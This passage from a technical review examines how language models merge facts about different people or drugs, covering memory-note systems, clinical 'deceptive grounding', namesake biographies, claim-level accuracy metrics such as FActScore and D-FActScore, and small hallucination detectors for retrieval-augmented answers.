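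A second model can check each update before the system relies on it. Yang and colleagues used such a checker during training to reward updates that kept the important facts, preserved the older notes and added nothing unsupported. Their model's corruption rate was 0.14%, about a fifth of the best competitor's, but the judge that produced these figures tested for much the same faults as the checker, which may favour a model trained on the checker's scores. When Yang and colleagues left those scores out of the training reward, the model's average score on a range of tasks fell from 66.3 to 58.7, but they don't report how the corruption rate changed.

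They also report that on HaluMem, only 6.1% of answers based on their model's notes were wrong or invented, compared with 19.2% for Mem0. But their rates for correct, wrong and missing answers add up to only 74%, which leaves about a quarter of the answers unaccounted for and makes the 6.1% unreliable.

Cleaner notes may improve the final answers less than one might hope. Ha and colleagues' system stores lasting facts, events and rules separately, and rereads each conversation for anything it missed. On HaluMem, 89.5% of its new notes were accurate, compared with 61.9% for the best of the original six systems. Part of that gain came from a different model and judge, since the accuracy was 74.5% when they used GPT-4o on a fifth of the data. The system's search then found about 90% of the facts needed to answer the questions, but only 59.5% of the answers were correct. Another 16.3% were wrong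 or invented, slightly more than the 15.2% for the best earlier system. The answering model, GPT-4.1-mini, evidently made many of its mistakes after receiving the notes.

Separating notes can also lower scores. On another set of questions, Ha and colleagues' system scored 76.3% with all its notes in one store and 69.7% when it divided them by type. Adding a step that chose which types to search raised the score to 74.2%, and following recorded links between related notes raised it to 79.4%. A developer who sorts notes by person should expect something similar, and would need to record links such as "reports to" so that the assistant can still answer questions about two people. The time needed to write notes is another obstacle on a phone. The system took 17.8 seconds to write ten notes, while MemOS, one of the systems in the comparison, took 0.2 seconds.

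Keeping the original text avoids bad notes. *MemFail* includes a simple system that stores each conversation word for word. It did best on questions about rules with conditions, which note-taking tends to damage, and worst on questions that required several scattered facts. It also put more text in the prompt than most of the other systems, so it is poorly suited to a small model with limited memory.

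Showing the model fewer notes is easier. In *MemFail*, going from five notes to 20 helped mainly when the search had been missing facts, and the longer lists led the model to answer from the wrong person's habits. Ha and colleagues found a similar trade-off. More notes raised average accuracy but made their system worse at declining questions that the conversation didn't answer.

None of these studies tested answering from one note at a time. The closest evidence is the experiment on namesakes by Wang, Prasad and colleagues, in which scores rose when a separate copy of the model read each passage. A developer could try the same by grouping notes by person, having the model write about each person separately, and joining the results with ordinary software, so that no prompt contains two people's details. This would work only if every note named its subject. It would also fail on questions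 such as where Duarte's manager works, if the answer is split between Duarte's notes and Reid's.

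## Clinical answers that give one drug another drug's evidence

Merged facts are especially dangerous in medicine, where an assistant may answer a question about one drug with trial results for another. In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) tested 13 models for this mistake and measured it in a system already in use. They call the mistake deceptive grounding because every claim in the answer comes from a real document, but one about the wrong drug.

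In their experiment, as in the setup in question, a model reads retrieved texts and writes an answer from them. But the texts are clinical documents instead of bullets, and the abstract gives one range of error rates for all 13 models, without separating small ones from large.

### How a drug acquires another drug's trial

Take two invented drugs for severe asthma: Ostrivel, which is new, and Quenalor, which is older. A doctor asks what evidence there is for Ostrivel, and the search returns two documents:

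- A regulator's notice: "We have approved Ostrivel for adults with severe asthma."
- A trial report: "Over 12 months, Quenalor reduced asthma attacks by 41% in 640 adults."

The model writes, "Regulators have approved Ostrivel for adults with severe asthma. In a 12-month trial with 640 adults, treatment reduced attacks by 41%." A reader would conclude that the trial tested Ostrivel. The model could accurately cite a separate, real document for each sentence.

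Caruzzo and colleagues used a factorial design, varying several features of the test independently and in combination to separate the effect of each one. Under the hardest conditions, the models' error rates ranged from 8% to 87%, but ordinary questions should cause far fewer errors.

Models with extra medical training reached 86.7%, apparently the worst result in the study. Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that specialised training makes the problem worse. One possible reason, though only a guess, is that this training teaches models what a good clinical answer looks like, with patient numbers and percentages, but doesn't teach them to check which drug the numbers belong to.

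### When there is no evidence to borrow

To find the cause, the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the documents. The misattribution disappeared, and all the remaining failures were inventions.

Once the documents no longer contained Quenalor's results, the models predictably stopped misattributing them, but they sometimes made up evidence instead of admitting that they had none. Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that the same trigger produces both errors, and that the documents determine which one occurs. If so, a developer who filters out documents about other drugs may replace some merged facts with invented details.

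Telling a model clearly that it may decline to answer might prevent both errors. This worked for the small models in Setiawan's tests when none of the passages contained an answer, though those questions were about general knowledge.

Some invented details may also be borrowed, but from the model's training instead of the documents. *What's in a Name?* (2026) asked models about drugs that don't exist and examined 70 answers that treated them as real. In 55 of these, at least some of the claims were true of real drugs, often because the model had inferred from the name which real drug the invented one resembled. Most of the answers that accepted a fake drug as real expressed no uncertainty. If a model gave Ostrivel a side effect remembered from a similar-sounding drug, it would count as an invented detail here, because no document in the prompt mentions it.

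### The rate in a working system

In the deployed system, Caruzzo and colleagues found deceptive grounding in 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs, or about 58 of them. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 6% and 10%. The observed rate is close to the lowest in the benchmark, but an error in one of every 13 answers is still a lot for a clinical tool.

The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs. A new drug has few published trials, so a search for its evidence will tend to return studies of older drugs for the same disease. The model's training data also contains less about the new drug. Either could explain the higher rate, and both would apply when someone asks a company's assistant about an employee who joined last week.

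### Why a claim-by-claim check passes the answer

Software that checks an answer for accuracy often splits it into short claims and looks for a text that supports each one. For the answer about Ostrivel, the check would go like this:

1. The software extracts four claims: regulators have approved Ostrivel for adults with severe asthma, the trial lasted 12 months, it had 640 adult patients, and treatment reduced attacks by 41%.
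2. It compares the claim about approval with the documents and finds support in the regulator's notice.
3. It compares the other three claims with the documents and finds support for all of them in the trial report.
4. It divides the four supported claims by the total of four and gives the answer a score of 100%.

The false part of the answer is the implied link between Ostrivel and the trial. None of the four claims contains that link, so the software never tests it. If one of the claims had been "Ostrivel reduced attacks by 41%", a careful checker would have found no document to support it. Whether the check catches the error therefore depends on how the answer is worded and how the software splits it into claims.

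Even a full name doesn't prevent merging when two people share it. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) had models write biographies from Wikipedia passages about people with the same name. Llama-2-13b wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography, but the biography combines two men. The swimmer Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and the Dick Hanley known for American football died in 1970.

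The biography scores 100% on FActScore, a widely used measure of accuracy:

FActScore = claims that any page supports ÷ all claims

Chiang and Lee point out that citation recall, which measures how many of an answer's sentences are supported by the documents they cite, has the same flaw. A sentence about the swimmer can cite the swimmer's page, and the next sentence can cite the footballer's. The models in their test cited too poorly to show the problem, scoring between 55% and 73%.

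### Adding enough detail to each claim

One remedy is to rewrite each claim so that it identifies its subject. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) use the claim "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", from an answer about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" lets the checker identify which page to use. The name alone isn't enough, because a page about a different Ann Jansson may seem to support the claim.

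Too much detail causes the opposite mistake. If the claim also includes Jansson's date of birth, a checker may reject it because a page about the right woman doesn't give that date. Gunjal and Durrett measured this with 812 claims and two simple rewriting methods. Their figures imply that the checker wrongly rejected about 2% of claims under one method and 10% under the other because the rewrite had added an unneeded detail.

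In their own method, GPT-4 Turbo first uses its training to determine whether several people or things share a name, and what kind of detail would distinguish them, such as a profession or a year of birth. It then adds only that detail. This works for people in Wikipedia but not for a firm's staff, because the model's training data doesn't show that the firm has two people called Alex Chen. For private notes, the software would have to get that information from the notes.

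### True statements in a false order

True details about the right subject can also combine into a false story. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took summaries of books and television episodes and changed the order of events. In one example, Mike is violent before he and Amy break up and before she goes out with John. The altered version keeps every event but places the outing first, so that it seems to provoke the violence.

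They then measured how often a checker scores a true summary higher than an altered one. Guessing would achieve this 50% of the time. FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini as its checker, did so 50.5% of the time, while the same model reached 64.2% when it compared the whole summary with the source. Splitting the text into claims therefore removed nearly all the information that GPT-4o-mini could use.

Small models did poorly even with the whole text. Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters scored just under 50%, and Qwen3-1.7B scored 50.9%. Qwen3-4B reached 57.9% and Qwen3-8B 59.4%, compared with 63.5% for Qwen3-32B. The test doesn't involve details that move from one person to another, and its sources average 4,200 words, far more than a short list of notes. But developers should be cautious about having a small model check its own answers, since the very small models couldn't distinguish true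 statements in the right order from true statements in the wrong order.

### A corrected score for biographies

Chiang and Lee corrected FActScore by requiring all the claims about one apparent person to match one real person. Their version, called D-FActScore, works in three steps:

1. Split the biography into claims.
2. Group the claims according to how many people a reader with no other knowledge would think the text describes.
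3. Match each group with one real person, and check its claims against only that person's page.

The corrected score is the share of all claims that pass. Suppose a biography of Dick Hanley makes ten claims, seven true only of the swimmer and three only of the footballer. FActScore is 100%. A reader would think the text was about one man, so all ten claims go into one group. The swimmer is the best match for that group, so the corrected score is 70%.

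If the biography had clearly introduced two men called Dick Hanley, there would be two groups and both would pass. The correction therefore penalises text that misleads readers about who did what, but not text that covers several people. One published example describes two men called Joseph F. Smith separately, a church leader and a politician, and scores 87% on both measures. Another, about John Hemming, mixes three men into one biography, and its score falls from 100% to 71%.

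The difference between the two scores estimates the share of details that belong to somebody else. Chiang and Lee tested five models on 500 shared names. Each prompt contained five 100-word passages, with titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)" that the models could have used to tell whom each passage was about. Language models did the grouping and checking for the full test. People also checked 100 biographies from each of three models.

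| Model | FActScore | Corrected score | Difference, in points | Difference in human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 90.0% | 87.7% | 2.3 | not tested |
| Llama-2-13b | 94.6% | 86.0% | 8.6 | 16.4 |
| Tulu-2-13b | 94.2% | 88.5% | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| Llama-2-70b | 94.8% | 86.4% | 8.4 | not tested |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 96.7% | 95.2% | 1.5 | 6.2 |

The biographies that people checked averaged 21 claims each, so a difference of 16.4 points means a typical Llama-2-13b biography contained three or four details about the wrong person. These biographies read as if they were about one person but drew on an average of 1.7 people. ChatGPT's biographies drew on an average of 2.3 people, of whom 2.2 were distinguishable.

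Vicuna, with 7 billion parameters, is the only small model in the table, and its result is one of the closest measurements to the setup in question. The model read several short texts and wrote a paragraph, and 2.3% of its details belonged to a namesake, or 4.5% with different examples in the prompt. The 3% slip rate assumed for the staff list falls between these figures.

These figures may be too low. On the 100 Llama-2-13b biographies that people also checked, the automatic method found a difference of 8.9 points, just over half of what the people found, so Vicuna's real rate could be considerably higher. But the figures may be too high for the staff list, because people with the same name are much easier to confuse than Ines Duarte and Tomas Reid. The human figures are uncertain too, since two people who checked the same Llama-2-13b biographies agreed on only 74% of individual claims.

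Size made little difference in this test. Llama-2-70b's corrected score was 0.4 points higher than Llama-2-13b's with one set of examples and 2.4 points higher with the other. The larger model mentioned more people but still failed to separate them. The choice of measure mattered more. Llama-2-13b scored higher than Tulu on FActScore in the human check because it copied sentences accurately from the passages, but Tulu scored higher on the corrected version because it kept namesakes apart better.

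ChatGPT's good result is surprising because GPT-3.5 was poor at separating namesakes in AmbigDocs. The difference may be due to the task, since a biography usually opens by introducing its subject, where the model can naturally add "the swimmer", while a short answer about a date or a birthplace has no such introduction.

According to the paper's abstract, the corrected score was more than 10 points lower for four open models, but in the detailed results the difference was that large only for Llama-2-13b. Chiang and Lee also acknowledge that their score misses other kinds of false links. For example, it would mark as correct the claims that Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain and that Tokyo has 14 million people, even if the text presented one as the cause of the other.

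### Checking whose evidence it is

In its automatic form, the corrected score can fail to detect that an answer describes the wrong drug. It matches each group of claims with the subject whose page supports the most of them. If an answer about Ostrivel consisted only of Quenalor's results and never named a drug, the best match would be Quenalor and the answer would score 100%. This is harmless in a test that accepts an answer about any Dick Hanley, but a doctor needs results for the drug they asked about.

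Caruzzo and colleagues instead start from the question. Their check, entity-attribution verification, tests whether the evidence an answer cites applies to the drug the user asked about. In the example, the trial report is about Quenalor but the question is about Ostrivel, so the answer fails.

According to human judgements, 97.0% of the answers this check flagged contained the error (its precision), and it flagged 98.7% of all the answers that contained the error (its recall). The researchers weighted the human judgements to correct for sampling some kinds of answer more heavily than others.

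At the deployed system's rate of 7.8%, 78 of every 1,000 answers would have deceptive grounding. A check with this precision and recall would find 77 of them, miss one, and wrongly flag about two good answers. But precision depends on how common the error is. If the researchers had measured precision and recall on a set where half the answers were wrong, the check would wrongly flag about 28 good answers per 1,000 in the deployed system, and its precision would fall to about 73%. That might still be acceptable, since wrongly flagging a good answer is less dangerous than letting a doctor rely on a false trial result.

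According to the abstract, no existing framework implements this check, but Chiang and Lee came close in 2024, and Zhu and colleagues use a similar rule to identify phantom merges. There seems to be no standard tool that applies the rule to answers from retrieved text.

A check for staff notes could work the same way. For each detail in an answer about Duarte, the software would look for support only in notes about Duarte. It would reject the Leeds office, which appears only in Reid's note. Like the fixes to stored notes, the check requires every note to name its subject.

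### A method that verifies names and numbers

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, check individual names, numbers and noun phrases instead of whole claims. For each one, their method selects the most relevant piece of retrieved text and calculates three scores:

- identity, for whether the same words appear in the text
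- meaning, for how similar the two are according to a language model
- consistency, for whether the numbers match.

The method combines these into a support score, with different weights for names and numbers. It then makes small changes, such as removing punctuation or leaving out the strongest piece of evidence, and recalculates the score. A large drop suggests the match was a coincidence. Without this stability test, the method's average score fell by 5.5 points, more than when the researchers removed any of the three alignment scores.

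The researchers used the results to train a language model to mark unsupported details in an answer. They scored it by how often it ranked a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Averaged over three sets of questions, the score was 84.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 79.6% for Llama-2-7B and 87.6% for Llama-2-13B. The best competing method scored two to three points lower with each model. On single details instead of whole answers, the scores were only 77% to 78%, and Llama-2-13B did barely better than the smaller models.

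Despite its name, the method doesn't directly test whether a detail belongs to the right person. Suppose it checks "Leeds" in the false sentence about Duarte. If it selects Duarte's bullet as evidence, the support score will correctly be low because "Leeds" is missing. If it selects Reid's, the word matches exactly. Identity and meaning each have a weight of 0.45 for names, so "Leeds" would score about as well as a correct detail. The formula adds a bonus when the evidence contains key words from the question, but only as part of the consistency score, which has a weight of 0.10.

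The stability test wouldn't distinguish the wrong detail from the correct one either. Removing Reid's bullet would remove the support for "Leeds", but removing Duarte's would also remove the support for "Porto", which is correct. A separate rule that looks for contradictions might catch the error, and the trained model may have learned more than the formulas contain. Jia and colleagues report no separate rate for details attached to the wrong subject, so their results don't show how well the method finds merged facts. Their published example is a different mistake, in which a model gives the correct heights of two mountains, 7,821 and 7,823 metres, and then calls the lower one taller.

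### Why small detectors fail when evidence is split

An assistant that runs on a phone needs a checker that fits on the phone too. The smallest checkers use natural language inference, in which a model scores how strongly one text supports another. They have trouble when the support comes from two passages, as Yang and Huang (2026), in *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System*, show with the claim that CityA is the capital of CountryA:

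| Text given to the detector | Support score |
|---|---|
| CityA is a capital city. | 0.030 |
| CityA is a city of CountryA. | 0.117 |
| Both sentences together | 0.632 |

Neither sentence is enough alone, so a detector that reads one passage at a time finds no support for a true claim that needs both. A low score also doesn't show whether the passage contradicts the claim or is about something else. When the passage was "I am a dog", the contradictory claim "I am a cat" scored 0.023 and the unrelated claim "You are a cat" scored 0.022.

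Yang and Huang address this by combining passages before the detector processes them. Their software cuts the passages into chunks, groups chunks with related meanings, and has the detector score each group. It then averages the scores, giving more weight to groups that are relevant to the answer, and accepts the answer if the average is above 0.4. In one case, no single passage identified Fabio Cannavaro as both the manager of a Chinese football club and a former captain. The highest score for a correct answer was 0.115 with separate passages and 0.842 after the software joined the two relevant ones.

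The researchers tested detectors on HotpotQA questions, each paired at random with a right or wrong answer. The table gives the detectors' accuracy on the hardest wrong answers, which the researchers describe as correct facts combined incorrectly.

| Detector | Parameters | Passages separate | Passages grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 60 million | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 300 million | 54.7% | 78.3% |
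| AlignScore-Large | 400 million | 49.9% | 70.6% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | about 1 billion | 78.3% | 85.0% |
| TrueTeacher | 11 billion | 81.1% | 80.2% |

Without grouping, the three smallest detectors did little better than chance. Grouping helped them most but did not improve the 11-billion-parameter detector. The version with HHEM has about 560 million parameters in total, takes 85 milliseconds per answer on a desktop graphics card and uses 2.1 gigabytes of memory. GPT-4o scored 79.8% on the same answers.

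Written reasoning also helped. Qwen3-0.6B scored 49.1% when it answered directly and 66.1% when it reasoned first. Yang and Huang claim a lead of more than 30 points over every other detector with fewer than a billion parameters, but their system leads the reasoning version of Qwen3-0.6B by 15 points across all three levels of difficulty.

These results may not carry over to merged facts. The published prompt for generating wrong answers specifies plausible but incorrect answers with subtle inconsistencies or wrong numbers, not two true facts joined wrongly, so many of the "hard" answers may contain other mistakes. The system also did badly on answers written from tables, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 41.0%, compared with 85.8% on question answering. Yang and Huang suggest that similarity of meaning is a poor guide to which value belongs to which label in a table,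 which has much the same structure as a bulleted list of staff.

Grouping could make merged facts harder to catch. A detector that processes Duarte's and Reid's bullets separately finds no support for the claim that Duarte works in Leeds. If it processes them together, it finds both "Duarte" and "Leeds", and a small detector may lose track of who works in which office. But a detector that never combines notes will reject a correct answer about where Duarte's manager works.

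Similarity is a poor basis for deciding which notes to combine, because all the bullets in a staff list are similar. It might be better to join two notes only when one names the subject of the other, such as "Duarte reports to Reid" and "Reid works in Leeds". The detector could then confirm that Duarte's manager works in Leeds without the notes on Olsen or Haddad. It would still have to distinguish Duarte's office from her manager's, but the notes would cover two people instead of four.
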